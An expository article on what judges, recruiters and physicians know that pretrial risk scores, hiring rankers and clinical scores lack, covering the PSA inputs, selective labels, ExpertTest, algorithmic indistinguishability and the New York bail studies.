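# Case-specific information that judges, caseworkers and recruiters hold and algorithms lack

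## What risk and ranking models are given, and what the people deciding can see

Courts, prisons, child-welfare agencies, hospitals and employers use statistical models to help make decisions about individuals. A pretrial risk assessment estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A recidivism score estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. A candidate-ranking model orders job applicants by how well they fit a vacancy. All of these models take as input a fixed list of features, which are facts about a person recorded in a fixed form, such as an age, a number of past convictions or a yes-or-no answer.

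In most of these settings a person still makes the final decision, and that person may know things the model was not given. A judge may know that the defendant lost his flat last week, or a recruiter may have had a call from an applicant's former manager with a warning. Researchers call this private information, which covers anything about the case that is available to the person but not to the model, whether or not it helps to predict the outcome. A decision that departs from the model's recommendation is called an override. The usual argument for allowing overrides is that people have private information worth using, and the usual argument against is that human decisions are noisy, meaning they vary in ways unrelated to the outcome.

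### The nine facts in a pretrial score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool in use in a number of US states and counties. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project that helps courts adopt it, publishes the full list of inputs. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, they are:

1. age at current arrest
2. current violent offence (with a separate item for people aged 20 or younger)
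3. pending charge at the time of the arrest
4. prior misdemeanour conviction
5. prior felony conviction
6. prior violent conviction
7. failure to appear in court in the past two years
8. failure to appear more than two years ago
9. prior sentence to incarceration

Software converts the answers into points and the points into three scores. The failure-to-appear score uses only four facts: a pending charge, any prior conviction, and missed hearings inside and outside the two-year window. The score for a new arrest uses seven facts. The score for a new violent arrest uses five and is reported as a yes-or-no flag. So any two defendants with no pending charge, no conviction and no missed hearing get the same failure-to-appear score, whatever else is true of them.

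Fitting facts into fixed categories also discards detail. Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) excludes threats and harassment from violent offences, so a defendant charged with threatening to kill a neighbour gets a "no" for violent offence unless another charge qualifies.

The list is short because its designers wanted only the factors that predicted best. *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* recounts that Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the tool, tested hundreds of possible factors on 746,525 cases from more than 300 jurisdictions and kept nine. (Predictive validity is how well a score or risk category separates people who later have the outcome from those who do not.) According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), variables available only by interviewing the defendant did not improve the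 predictions. This challenges the assumption that knowing more about a person must help. But the result concerns standard questions, averaged over a very large number of cases, so a fact that applies to only a few people could still be decisive for them.

The PSA does not use income, education, home address, drug-use history, family status, employment, race, gender or religion, according to California Courts' *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*. COMPAS, a commercial recidivism tool, does cover substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation, according to the R Street Institute (2023), although its exact factors are a trade secret. A defendant's living situation is therefore a feature for COMPAS but private information for a judge who has only a PSA score, so whether a fact is private depends on the model.

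A judge who uses the PSA also sees the features, because APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges courts to print the result on each of the nine factors next to the three scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) has the fullest inventory of what judges see beyond the features, based on reports that bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city received between 2016 and 2020. The city had its own risk tool, but the reports are a fair guide to what reaches a judge. Besides the scores and features, they gave the defendant's race and gender, a detailed description of the charges, the place of residence and a telephone number if there was one. A pretrial officer could note aggravating factors, and did so in about 10% of cases. The officer could also recommend an override with a supervisor's approval, and did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always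 to recommend detention.

One redacted report concerns a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The officer noted a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, evidence of mental illness that might prove harmful, and the fact that the defendant was already on pretrial release for similar charges. None of those notes was itself an input to the score. Judges in that city generally decided from the report before the hearing, then announced the decision over a video link in under five minutes, typically without asking the defendant anything.

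### What a candidate-ranking model takes in

Eightfold, which sells hiring software, ranks applicants with a model called Match Score. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written by four of its staff, describes the model's inputs. A parser removes the applicant's name, location, telephone number and other identifying details from the résumé, and divides the rest into segments such as skills, experience and education. The model takes the masked text, these segments and the job description, and returns a score from 1 to 5. In the company's test, the predicted outcome was whether the applicant had reached an on-site interview, received an offer or been hired.

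Some products use much less information. Candidate Skills Match, sold by the software company Workday, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and grades their overlap from "strong" to "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which is hearing a discrimination suit over the tool. Workday says the calculation does not include how recently the candidate acquired a skill, how long they used it, or how many years they have worked in total. A recruiter can usually work out all three from the dates on the same résumé.

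Spotlight, a second Workday product, uses more information than the first, including location, minimum years of experience, education level and major, according to a court letter quoted in PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* (2025). In an August 2026 release note, Workday describes a further step that checks each requirement, including non-numerical ones, separately against the parsed résumé. As hiring models use more features, recruiters hold less information that the models lack.

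Behzad, Devic and colleagues explain in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* that the relevance score in LinkedIn's recruiter search combines estimates of how likely a person is to be qualified and to reply to the recruiter. They base this on LinkedIn's published papers, some of them several years old. The result cards they collected showed the recruiter the person's name, which Eightfold's parser would remove, as well as their headline, education, experience, skills, closeness of connection and often a photograph.

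Later in the process, a recruiter may also have information from a phone call, an interview, a reference and a conversation with the hiring manager about what went wrong with the last person in the post. But people and models also disagree when both have only the résumé. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports limited agreement between recruiters' ratings of real résumés and those of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Disagreement with a model is therefore weak evidence that the human knows something extra, because the two may weigh the same facts differently.

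### Six kinds of extra information

Judges and recruiters have various kinds of information that the model's features leave out, and it helps to group this information by why it might matter.

Some of the information that models lack is already on file, but their designers left it out. A pretrial officer's notes may record a defendant's employment or history of drug use, but the PSA doesn't use either. UKG, another software vendor, tells customers that skills beyond those the job asks for have no effect on its match score, so an applicant's fluent Portuguese doesn't affect the score unless the employer listed it for the job.

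Other information exists only in text or speech. This might be the police narrative behind the defendant's harassment charge, which the PSA codes only as "not violent", or a former manager's hesitation when discussing the candidate on the phone. The résumé used to be the obvious example in hiring, but a model that takes in the whole text no longer lacks that information.

In a hearing or interview, a judge may notice that a defendant seems not to follow what is happening on the video link, or a recruiter may find that a candidate cannot explain a project listed on her own résumé. Much of what they notice has no predictive value. Angelova and colleagues give features of a defendant's appearance as an example of such private information.

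The people deciding may also know rare facts that plainly change the prediction for one case but are not features in the model. For example, a defendant may be due to have an operation on the morning of the hearing, or a candidate may have built, for another firm, the system this employer wants. These facts are called broken-leg cues, after an example discussed below.

A judge or recruiter may also know what help is available to a person. A defendant's sister may have offered to drive him to court, or a treatment programme may have a free place. A job candidate may not know one piece of software that a colleague could teach her in a week. Unlike the information described above, this knowledge concerns the effect of an action, whereas a risk score forecasts what will happen under the usual arrangements. Courts that use the PSA pair it with a local table, the Release Conditions Matrix, which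 matches scores to conditions of release but doesn't account for offers like the sister's.

The last kind consists of facts that matter for a goal other than prediction. A defendant may be the only carer of a small child, which makes detention more harmful without making a missed hearing less likely. A candidate may lack permission to work in the country, which doesn't affect how well she would do the job. The law on whether decision-makers may weigh such facts varies. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider a fact only as far as it bears on the risk of missed hearings or new arrests. Sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once.

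### Why a fact is missing from a model

When a model lacks information about a case, the most common reason is that nobody recorded it. Recording it takes staff time, and a model that depends on interviews stops working when the interviews stop. The mid-Atlantic city suspended its tool in early 2020 because the pandemic had ended in-person interviews.

A fact can also be too rare for a model to learn from. If something is true of one defendant in 10,000, the PSA's 746,525 development cases would contain about 75 examples, perhaps enough for a rough estimate. The 37,855 bail cases that Angelova and colleagues analysed would contain about four, and most employers have far fewer records.

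For a long time, models could not use unstructured material, such as a letter or a conversation, because they needed columns of numbers. Language models have made this less of an obstacle. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system that ranks people and jobs partly from the text of members' profiles. The six kinds of fact still differ a great deal in how easy they are to encode, that is, to turn into features that a model can use.

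The law bars models from using some facts, especially race, and designers often exclude others as a precaution. These rules are easier to apply to a model than to a person. The mid-Atlantic city's score did not use race, but the judge could see race in the same report as the score. A decision-maker's private information therefore includes things they ought to disregard.

Finally, some information is easy to fake. An applicant can add a skill to a résumé in seconds, and has a reason to do so if listing it raises their score. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, checked for discrepancies between the skills on candidates' résumés and an AI assessment of the same people. A court's record of convictions is much harder to embellish, which is one advantage of basing a pretrial score on court files. An interviewer who asks a follow-up question may catch an exaggeration that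 a model would treat as true, but may also be swayed by it.

### The broken leg, and what happened when researchers counted

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case for private information in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, an equation uses a few facts about a professor to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and puts the chance at, say, 90%. Any sensible person who learned that the professor had just broken his leg would know to lower that estimate. The equation has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one.

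Meehl's book is better known for its review of about twenty studies that compared clinicians' judgement with a statistical rule, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the rule did as well or better. By the time Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were nearly a hundred comparisons, with much the same result. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies and found that statistical rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians in only 6% to 16%.

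Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggested that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many "broken leg" exceptions, so more of their corrections are wrong than right. Similarly, Grove and colleagues found that human predictions did relatively worse when the material included a clinical interview, where one would expect clinicians to have the most private information. Later studies examine the same problem in the daily practice of prison and probation staff who override recidivism scores.

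Many of the comparisons in this literature gave the human and the formula much the same material, so they measure which combines facts better. All of them measure which is more accurate, not whether the human knows anything the formula lacks.

### Less accurate, and still informative

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, have a notation that keeps the two questions apart. X stands for the features, U for the private information and Y for the outcome. Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the human's prediction of Y. The outcome depends on both sorts of information and on chance, and so does the prediction:

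Y = f(X, U) + ε₁

Ŷ = g(X, U) + ε₂

Here f is how the world works, g is how the human reasons, ε₁ is luck and ε₂ is noise in the human's judgement. A model can use X but not U. If Ŷ still helps predict Y among people with the same X, the human adds information that no model built on X could supply.

Their illustration uses the simplest case, Y = X + U + ε₁, where the three terms are independent and each averages zero. The model sees only X, so the best it can do is predict X. The expert sees both X and U but uses only their signs, and adds some noise. For some distributions, the model is much more accurate than the expert. But the expert's prediction still contains information about the sign of U, which the model lacks. Such information is necessary for complementarity, where a human and a model together decide better than either alone. It is not sufficient, because somebody still has to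 separate the useful part of the expert's opinion from the rest.

An example with invented numbers shows the same thing in a courtroom. Take 1,000 defendants with identical features, of whom 200 will miss court if released. Any model that uses only those features must give them all the same risk, 20%. Suppose 100 of them have just lost their housing, and 60 of those 100 will miss court. Of the other 900, 140 will miss court, a rate of 15.6%. Three judges each flag the people they expect to miss court. The first flags only the 100 who lost their housing. The second flags those 100 and, out of unfounded suspicion, 100 of the others at random. The third flags 200 people by a cue unrelated to the outcome, such as how they dress.

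| Who gets a flag | Flagged | Flagged who miss court | Flagged who would have come | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (model alone) | 0 | – | – | 800 |
| The 100 who lost their housing | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 | 820 |
| Those 100, plus 100 at random | 200 | about 76 (38%) | about 124 | about 751 |
| 200 by an irrelevant cue | 200 | 40 (20%) | 160 | 680 |

The judge who adds random suspicions is right about 751 times, compared with 800 for a model that expects everyone to turn up. But the people she flags miss court at nearly twice the average rate, so her flags contain information that the model lacks. The judge with the irrelevant cue is also less accurate than the model, and his flags contain no information about who will miss court. Both judges use private information in the sense defined above, and both override the model 200 times.

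The noise harms defendants. If everyone flagged is detained, the judge who goes by housing alone detains two people who would have come to court for every three who would not. The two rises to about five when the random suspicions are added, and to twelve with the irrelevant cue.

### Selective labels

No court could draw up that table from its own records, because it would have to release all 1,000 people to learn that 200 of them would miss court. In practice, outcomes are visible only for people whom a decision-maker released, hired or otherwise selected, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. This problem affected the PSA from the start. APPR's *Pretrial Readiness* notes that only about half of the cases gathered to develop it were usable, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete.

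Suppose the judge who goes by housing detains the 100 defendants without it. The court's files then record 900 released defendants and 140 missed hearings, a rate of 15.6%. They don't record the 60 missed hearings that her decisions prevented. An analyst who fits a model to these files will put the risk for this group at 15.6% when the true figure is 20%, and can't learn from them that housing matters, because no one without housing was released. Angelova and colleagues write this error as the misconduct rate among everyone below a given risk score minus the rate among those actually released, which here comes to 4.4 percentage points. The error grows the more a judge knows about who would misbehave, and it disappears when release decisions are unrelated to who would have misbehaved. The judge with the irrelevant cue meets that condition. He releases 800 people and 160 of them miss court,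 so the rate in his files is the correct 20%.

Employers have the same gap, since they never learn how the applicants they turned down would have performed in the job. Match Score avoids it by using interviews, offers and hires as the outcomes, which are recorded for rejected applicants too. But these outcomes are employers' decisions, made partly on private information, and a model that predicts them well may still be a poor guide to who can do the job.

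## Emergency-room triage: testing whether experts know something the data do not

Useful private information is easier to look for in hospitals than in courts, because hospitals often learn what happened to the patients they sent home as well as those they admitted. This reduces the problem of selective labels. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur and colleagues used emergency-room records to test whether physicians know anything useful that a standard risk score leaves out.

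Comparing the physicians' accuracy with the score's would not answer that question, as shown by the earlier example of Y = X + U + ε₁, in which a noisy expert uses only the signs of X and U. When Alur and colleagues simulated this example with X between −2 and 2 and U between −1 and 1, the algorithm's mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. The best linear rescaling of the expert's predictions only reduced their error to 1.92.

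A second, equally noisy expert who ignores U and uses only the sign of X also has a mean squared error of 2.67. The first expert always gets the direction of U right but treats its size as 1, when on average it is a half, and the error from overstating the size cancels the benefit of knowing the direction. The two experts are therefore equally accurate, although only the first has information that no algorithm built on X could supply.

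### How ExpertTest works

Alur and colleagues call their test ExpertTest. Its null hypothesis, the claim it tries to reject, is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X. In other words, among patients with the same features, the physician's decision is unrelated to what happens next. If a physician admits one of two identical-looking patients and sends the other home, it should then be pure chance which of them turns out to need the bed. The test has four steps:

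1. **Pair the cases.** Find the two cases with the closest features, set them aside, and repeat until there are L pairs. Ideally the features in each pair are identical.
2. **Count the expert's errors** in the real data.
3. **Swap predictions.** Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, exchange the expert's two predictions, leaving the features and outcomes alone. This produces one synthetic dataset. Repeat the whole step many times, say 1,000.
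4. **Read off the p-value.** Find the share of synthetic datasets in which the expert makes fewer errors than in the real one, breaking ties at random. This share is, very nearly, the probability that an expert without private information would have done so well by luck. If it is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%, reject the null hypothesis.

Suppose two men arrive with the same features, and the physician admits the first and sends the second home. The first later needs an urgent procedure and the second recovers. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. If the outcomes had been reversed, the swap would have corrected two errors. If the physician had admitted both men, or both had recovered, the swap would have changed nothing. So when decisions and outcomes are both yes-or-no, only pairs that differ in both can affect the result. Swapping the decisions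 in such a pair adds or removes one wrongful admission and one wrongful discharge, so the result doesn't depend on which error is worse.

On simulated data from the model above, the test detected the first expert's use of U in 94% of runs. When the pairs were matched on U as well, so that the expert had no private information, the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in 3% of runs.

Poorly matched pairs can produce false positives. If one patient in a pair looks slightly sicker on the recorded features, a physician who uses only those features can pick the right one, and this will look like private information. In a simulation with 500 cases and three finely graded features, Alur and colleagues forced every case into a pair, and the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis every time. The test therefore works best with a short list of coarse features.

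The test can also miss expertise in a small sample. With 200 simulated cases, an expert had to be right on roughly 75% of pairs before the test detected the expertise in 80% of runs. With 1,200 cases, about 60% was enough. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that the expert knows nothing extra.

### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. The standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine features: two blood measurements (urea nitrogen and haemoglobin), blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease or black stools, or has fainted. The score runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines say that patients who score 0 or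 1 can safely go home.

The score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The hospital's records may not include this either, but a physician can ask.

The study treats each admission as a prediction that the patient will have an adverse outcome, meaning an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had such an outcome. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

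| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

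Most of the rules make more correct decisions than the physicians. But physicians try hard not to send home anyone in danger, and the one rule that matches their 99% success rate at this admits slightly more of the patients who could have gone home. Whether the rules or the physicians are better therefore depends on how many unnecessary admissions are worth accepting to avoid one dangerous discharge.

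ExpertTest produced clearer evidence on the separate question of whether the physicians knew something extra. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine features. Swapping the two patients' decisions would have changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, and in 42 of those the physicians had admitted the right patient (p < 0.001). The test needs many patients, however. With only 100 pairs, the split was five to one and the p-value was 0.061.

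This is strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained information that no algorithm could get from the nine features. It doesn't show that this information would change many decisions. The other 956 pairs had no effect on the result, partly because the physicians admitted nearly everyone.

The test also can't show what information the physicians used. It may have been the use of blood thinners, or how ill the patient looked. It may also have been a more exact version of a feature, because the score reduces pulse to a yes-or-no value and blood pressure to a few levels. Alur and colleagues checked this last possibility by pairing patients on the original measurements. Swaps that added errors still outnumbered those that removed them, by 36 to 6 in 1,000 pairs. No two patients matched exactly this time, though most pairs were very close. A model with more features, such as a list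 of current medicines, might capture some of what the physicians knew.

A more serious problem is that the decision to admit may affect the recorded outcome. An urgent procedure during an admitted patient's stay counts as an adverse outcome, while a patient who goes home has one on record only if they die or return with bleeding to the same hospital system. Of two equally sick patients, the admitted one may therefore be more likely to have an adverse outcome recorded, which would make the physicians look well informed even if they had chosen at random. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited, because a specialist usually makes the later decision about a procedure and the records show most returns. But they acknowledge that their method assumes the decision to admit has no effect on the outcome. This effect might explain part of the 42 to 2 split, which is too uneven to be luck.

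### Cases that look the same to every model

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, a follow-up on the same data, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups of patients with identical features. This exact matching left only a handful of people in most groups, which was enough to suggest that physicians add information on average, but not to show which patients they add it for.

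Their solution was to group patients who look the same to a model, even if their features differ. They call such patients algorithmically indistinguishable. The analyst first chooses a class of models, F, that it would be feasible to use. A set of cases S is algorithmically indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and zero when they have no straight-line relationship, and α is a small tolerance. The condition means that, within S, no model in the class helps much in predicting who will have the outcome. A 50-year-old with a fast pulse and a 70-year-old with a normal one could belong to the same set if none of the models can use these differences to predict their outcomes.

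If the human's predictions vary with the outcome inside such a set, the human is adding something that the models don't. The analyst can then fit a straight line within each set to predict the outcome Y from the human's prediction Ŷ. Alur and colleagues prove that this line has a lower mean squared error than any model in the class, by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α, whenever that quantity is positive. Where the human adds nothing, the line is flat, so the human's prediction has no effect. The method can therefore also help to choose which cases to refer to a person.

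For the bleeding patients, the class consisted of decision trees with at most three questions in a row, which could use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score as well as its inputs. This reduced the 669 groups to seven sets. In the 724 patients the researchers had held back for testing, the physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within these sets.

But adding the physicians' decisions reduced the mean squared error of the predictions only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance. So the evidence that physicians know something that isn't in the data is much stronger than the evidence that adding their decisions improves predictions across all patients.

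### Absent information and unextracted information

The same idea gives a different kind of result for chest X-rays. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared how well three radiologists and eight algorithms from a public competition's leaderboard detected atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 X-rays. The correct answer for each X-ray was the majority vote of five other radiologists. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well.

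On 148 of the X-rays, however, all eight algorithms predicted disease. These patients were indistinguishable to the algorithms, because a prediction that never changes can't separate the sick from the healthy. The radiologists correctly cleared some of them. The percentages in the paper imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 did not, which gives these counts:

| Who reads the X-ray | Sick patients identified, out of 106 | Healthy patients cleared, out of 42 | Correct answers, out of 148 |
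|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight algorithms | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists were right about as often as the algorithms, or less often, because they missed some sick patients while clearing healthy ones. Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed the algorithms on these X-rays, but they measured performance with a correlation that is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer.

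Even so, the radiologists' opinions were informative. Only 28% of the 148 patients were healthy, but 18 of the 35 whom the first radiologist cleared were healthy (51%). A hospital that considered a missed collapse much worse than a false alarm might still prefer the algorithms' answer. The results were similar for two of the four other conditions in the study, and the data were too limited to be sure about the other two.

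These radiologists had no private information, because they saw only the image the algorithms were given. Anything they added was therefore already in the image, and the algorithms had failed to extract it. The physicians who treated bleeding patients could question and examine them, so these physicians may have had information that was missing from the model's inputs.

This distinction affects what to do about a gap between a human and a model. A better model may extract what the radiologists saw, and the eight models in this comparison date from 2021 or earlier. But even a better model can't detect that a patient takes blood thinners if nothing in its inputs reflects it. Somebody has to record that fact or let the physician use it.

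With exactly matched pairs, ExpertTest detects only information missing from the data, because no model can separate two cases with identical inputs. A test based on algorithmic indistinguishability can also detect information that is in the data but that the models fail to use, so an analyst has to know what the human saw to tell which kind the test found.

Features can leave out information that was in the material they came from. In another test, Alur and colleagues used a study in which people looked at photographs of teams who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The models received only 33 features drawn from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. A model built on those features was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But the people's guesses helped to predict success among teams that a large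 class of decision trees couldn't tell apart. A model given the whole photograph might have found what the people were using.

### Giving radiologists the patient's history

A more direct way to find out whether information the algorithm lacks is useful is to give it to some experts and withhold it from others. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, and whether they saw the predictions of an AI model that had only the X-ray.

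In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read 15 patients' X-rays under each of the four combinations and never saw the same patient twice. In another, radiologists read every patient's X-ray under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, so the researchers could see how a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changed with the information provided.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example of how a patient's history can help interpret an X-ray. A cloudy area may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, it is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a greater concern.

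Clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Because the researchers controlled who saw it, this is stronger evidence than the bleeding study that information missing from the data is useful. But they measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest specialists who had also seen the history. Giving radiologists the same history could bring their diagnoses closer to the specialists' even where the history was misleading. Agarwal and colleagues report that their results hold under several other standards of accuracy.

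The AI predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, the researchers modelled how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion (b was less than d). They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image.

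An invented example shows how the second mistake, double counting, can do harm. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist notices a shadow that is three times as common in people with the disease, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. The AI then flags the patient because of the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the flag as new evidence, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%, when the chance should still be 43% because the AI has added no new information. Agarwal and colleagues show that double counting can make the AI's predictions harmful, while giving them too little weight would not do so by itself.

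The value of clinical history also depends on the disease. *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of radiologists' written reasoning about chest X-rays, has 84,515 readings for which some clinical context was available. Readings that referred to this context were correct 29.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for the rest. The comparison wasn't randomised, so radiologists may have mentioned the context more often in easier cases. The difference was largest for conditions that the referring doctor's note often names or strongly implies, such as an enlarged heart in a patient with known heart failure. Some of what looks like a radiologist's extra knowledge is therefore an opinion that another doctor has already written down.

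Models could use some of this material too. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found that discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays often contain enough information to predict, without the image, what a later X-ray will show. One practical obstacle, according to Agarwal and colleagues, is that US privacy law requires someone to review patients' text records by hand before researchers can build a dataset from them, which makes large text collections much harder to assemble than image collections.

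## Bail in New York, a mid-Atlantic city and Dane County: judges against risk scores

Selective labels are a bigger problem in courts than in hospitals, and any comparison of judges with risk scores has to deal with that problem first. Researchers have done this in different ways in New York City, in the mid-Atlantic city described earlier and in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judges compare poorly with the scores in the first two places and rather well in the third.

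Pretrial risk scores leave plenty of room for a judge to add useful information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Their predictive validity ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.7, if one defendant goes on to miss court and another does not, the first has the higher risk score only about 70% of the time.

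### Detaining more of the people whom lenient judges released

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions after arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, about 758,000 cases before exclusions. They trained a model on recorded facts about released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it.

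Their solution to selective labels, the contraction method, relies on differences in leniency between judges. Within a given courtroom and shift, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar mixes of defendants. The lenient judges release many people whom a strict judge would have detained, so the outcomes for those people are known. The analyst starts with everyone the lenient judges released, then uses the algorithm to detain the riskiest of them until the release rate falls to that of the strict judges. The numbers in the table are invented.

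| | Lenient judges | Lenient judges' releases, cut down by the algorithm | Strict judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Released and missed court | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Share of those released who missed court | 20% | 13% | 19% |

The algorithm and the strict judges each release 70 people, but four fewer of the algorithm's 70 miss court. The comparison uses only recorded outcomes, because everyone the algorithm detains was in fact released and their behaviour afterwards is on file. The method can't test releasing people the lenient judges detained, because there is no outcome on file for them.

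For the same reason, contraction doesn't test an algorithm working alone. The ten people whom the lenient judges detained stay in detention in the middle column, and the judges may have used private information to choose them. The method tests whether judges or the algorithm are better at choosing the next 20 people to detain, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm was better.

They also simulated a court that ranks every defendant by predicted risk and releases those with the lowest. This court could have up to 24.7% fewer missed hearings while detaining the same number of people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed hearings. These are the study's best-known figures, but they depend on a stronger assumption than contraction does, because the simulated court releases some people whom the real judges detained. The researchers had to estimate how those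 people would have behaved by using data on released defendants with similar recorded facts. The estimates would be too optimistic if the judges had good reasons for detention that were not on record, so the researchers also checked how the gains changed under less favourable assumptions.

### A model of the judge's habits

Kleinberg and colleagues had a more direct test of what the judges' private information was worth. It compares the judges with a model of themselves:

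1. Train a model to predict, from the recorded facts, whether a judge will release a defendant. This model learns from the judges' decisions and never sees who missed court.
2. Rank the defendants by their predicted chance of release.
3. Release them in that order until the release rate matches the judges' own.
4. Compare the two sets of released defendants to see which missed court more often.

The model copies how judges respond to recorded facts, including any mistakes they make. If judges give too much weight to drug charges, so does the model. But it treats any two people with the same recorded facts alike, so it can't copy a judge's reactions to anything else. Some of those reactions are to useful private information, and others are noise.

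Suppose a judge usually releases people charged with shoplifting who have a clean record. She detains two of them, the first because he slouches and mutters, and the second because his lawyer accidentally reveals that he is about to leave the state. The model would have released both, correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second, so whether it does better than the judge depends on how often she meets each kind of case.

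In New York, a model that predicted the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, so their departures from their usual practice did more harm than good. The judges may have been influenced by their mood or by a defendant's appearance. A later section discusses research on appearance that uses mugshots.

The judges may still have known something useful, because noise in their decisions can outweigh the benefit of private information. ExpertTest, which Alur and colleagues applied to emergency physicians, is designed to detect any useful information. The predicted-judge test is harder to pass because the information has to improve decisions more than the noise worsens them.

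### Decisions that no private information could justify

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) re-examined the New York cases in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, a report from the University of Chicago Crime Lab. They took the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, who together had decided 243,118 cases, and checked whether any private information, however good, could have made each judge's decisions reasonable.

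The check depends on limits on how risky the detained defendants could have been. Suppose the 100 defendants in each column of the table above all had similar recorded facts. The lenient judges released 90, of whom 18 missed court. Even if all ten of the people they detained would have missed court, the total would be 28. A strict judge who saw a similar 100 released 70, of whom 13 missed court. So at most 15 of the 30 people she detained, or 50%, would have missed court.

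Rambachan and Ludwig sorted defendants into ten bands by predicted risk and calculated, for each band, an upper limit on the share of detained defendants who would have missed court if released. A judge who predicts accurately should detain people only if they are riskier than those she releases. If 60% of the people she released from the highest band missed court, and at most 50% of those she detained from a lower band would have, she released the riskier group and detained the less risky one. Her private information about individuals can't justify those decisions, because she was wrong on average about whole groups.

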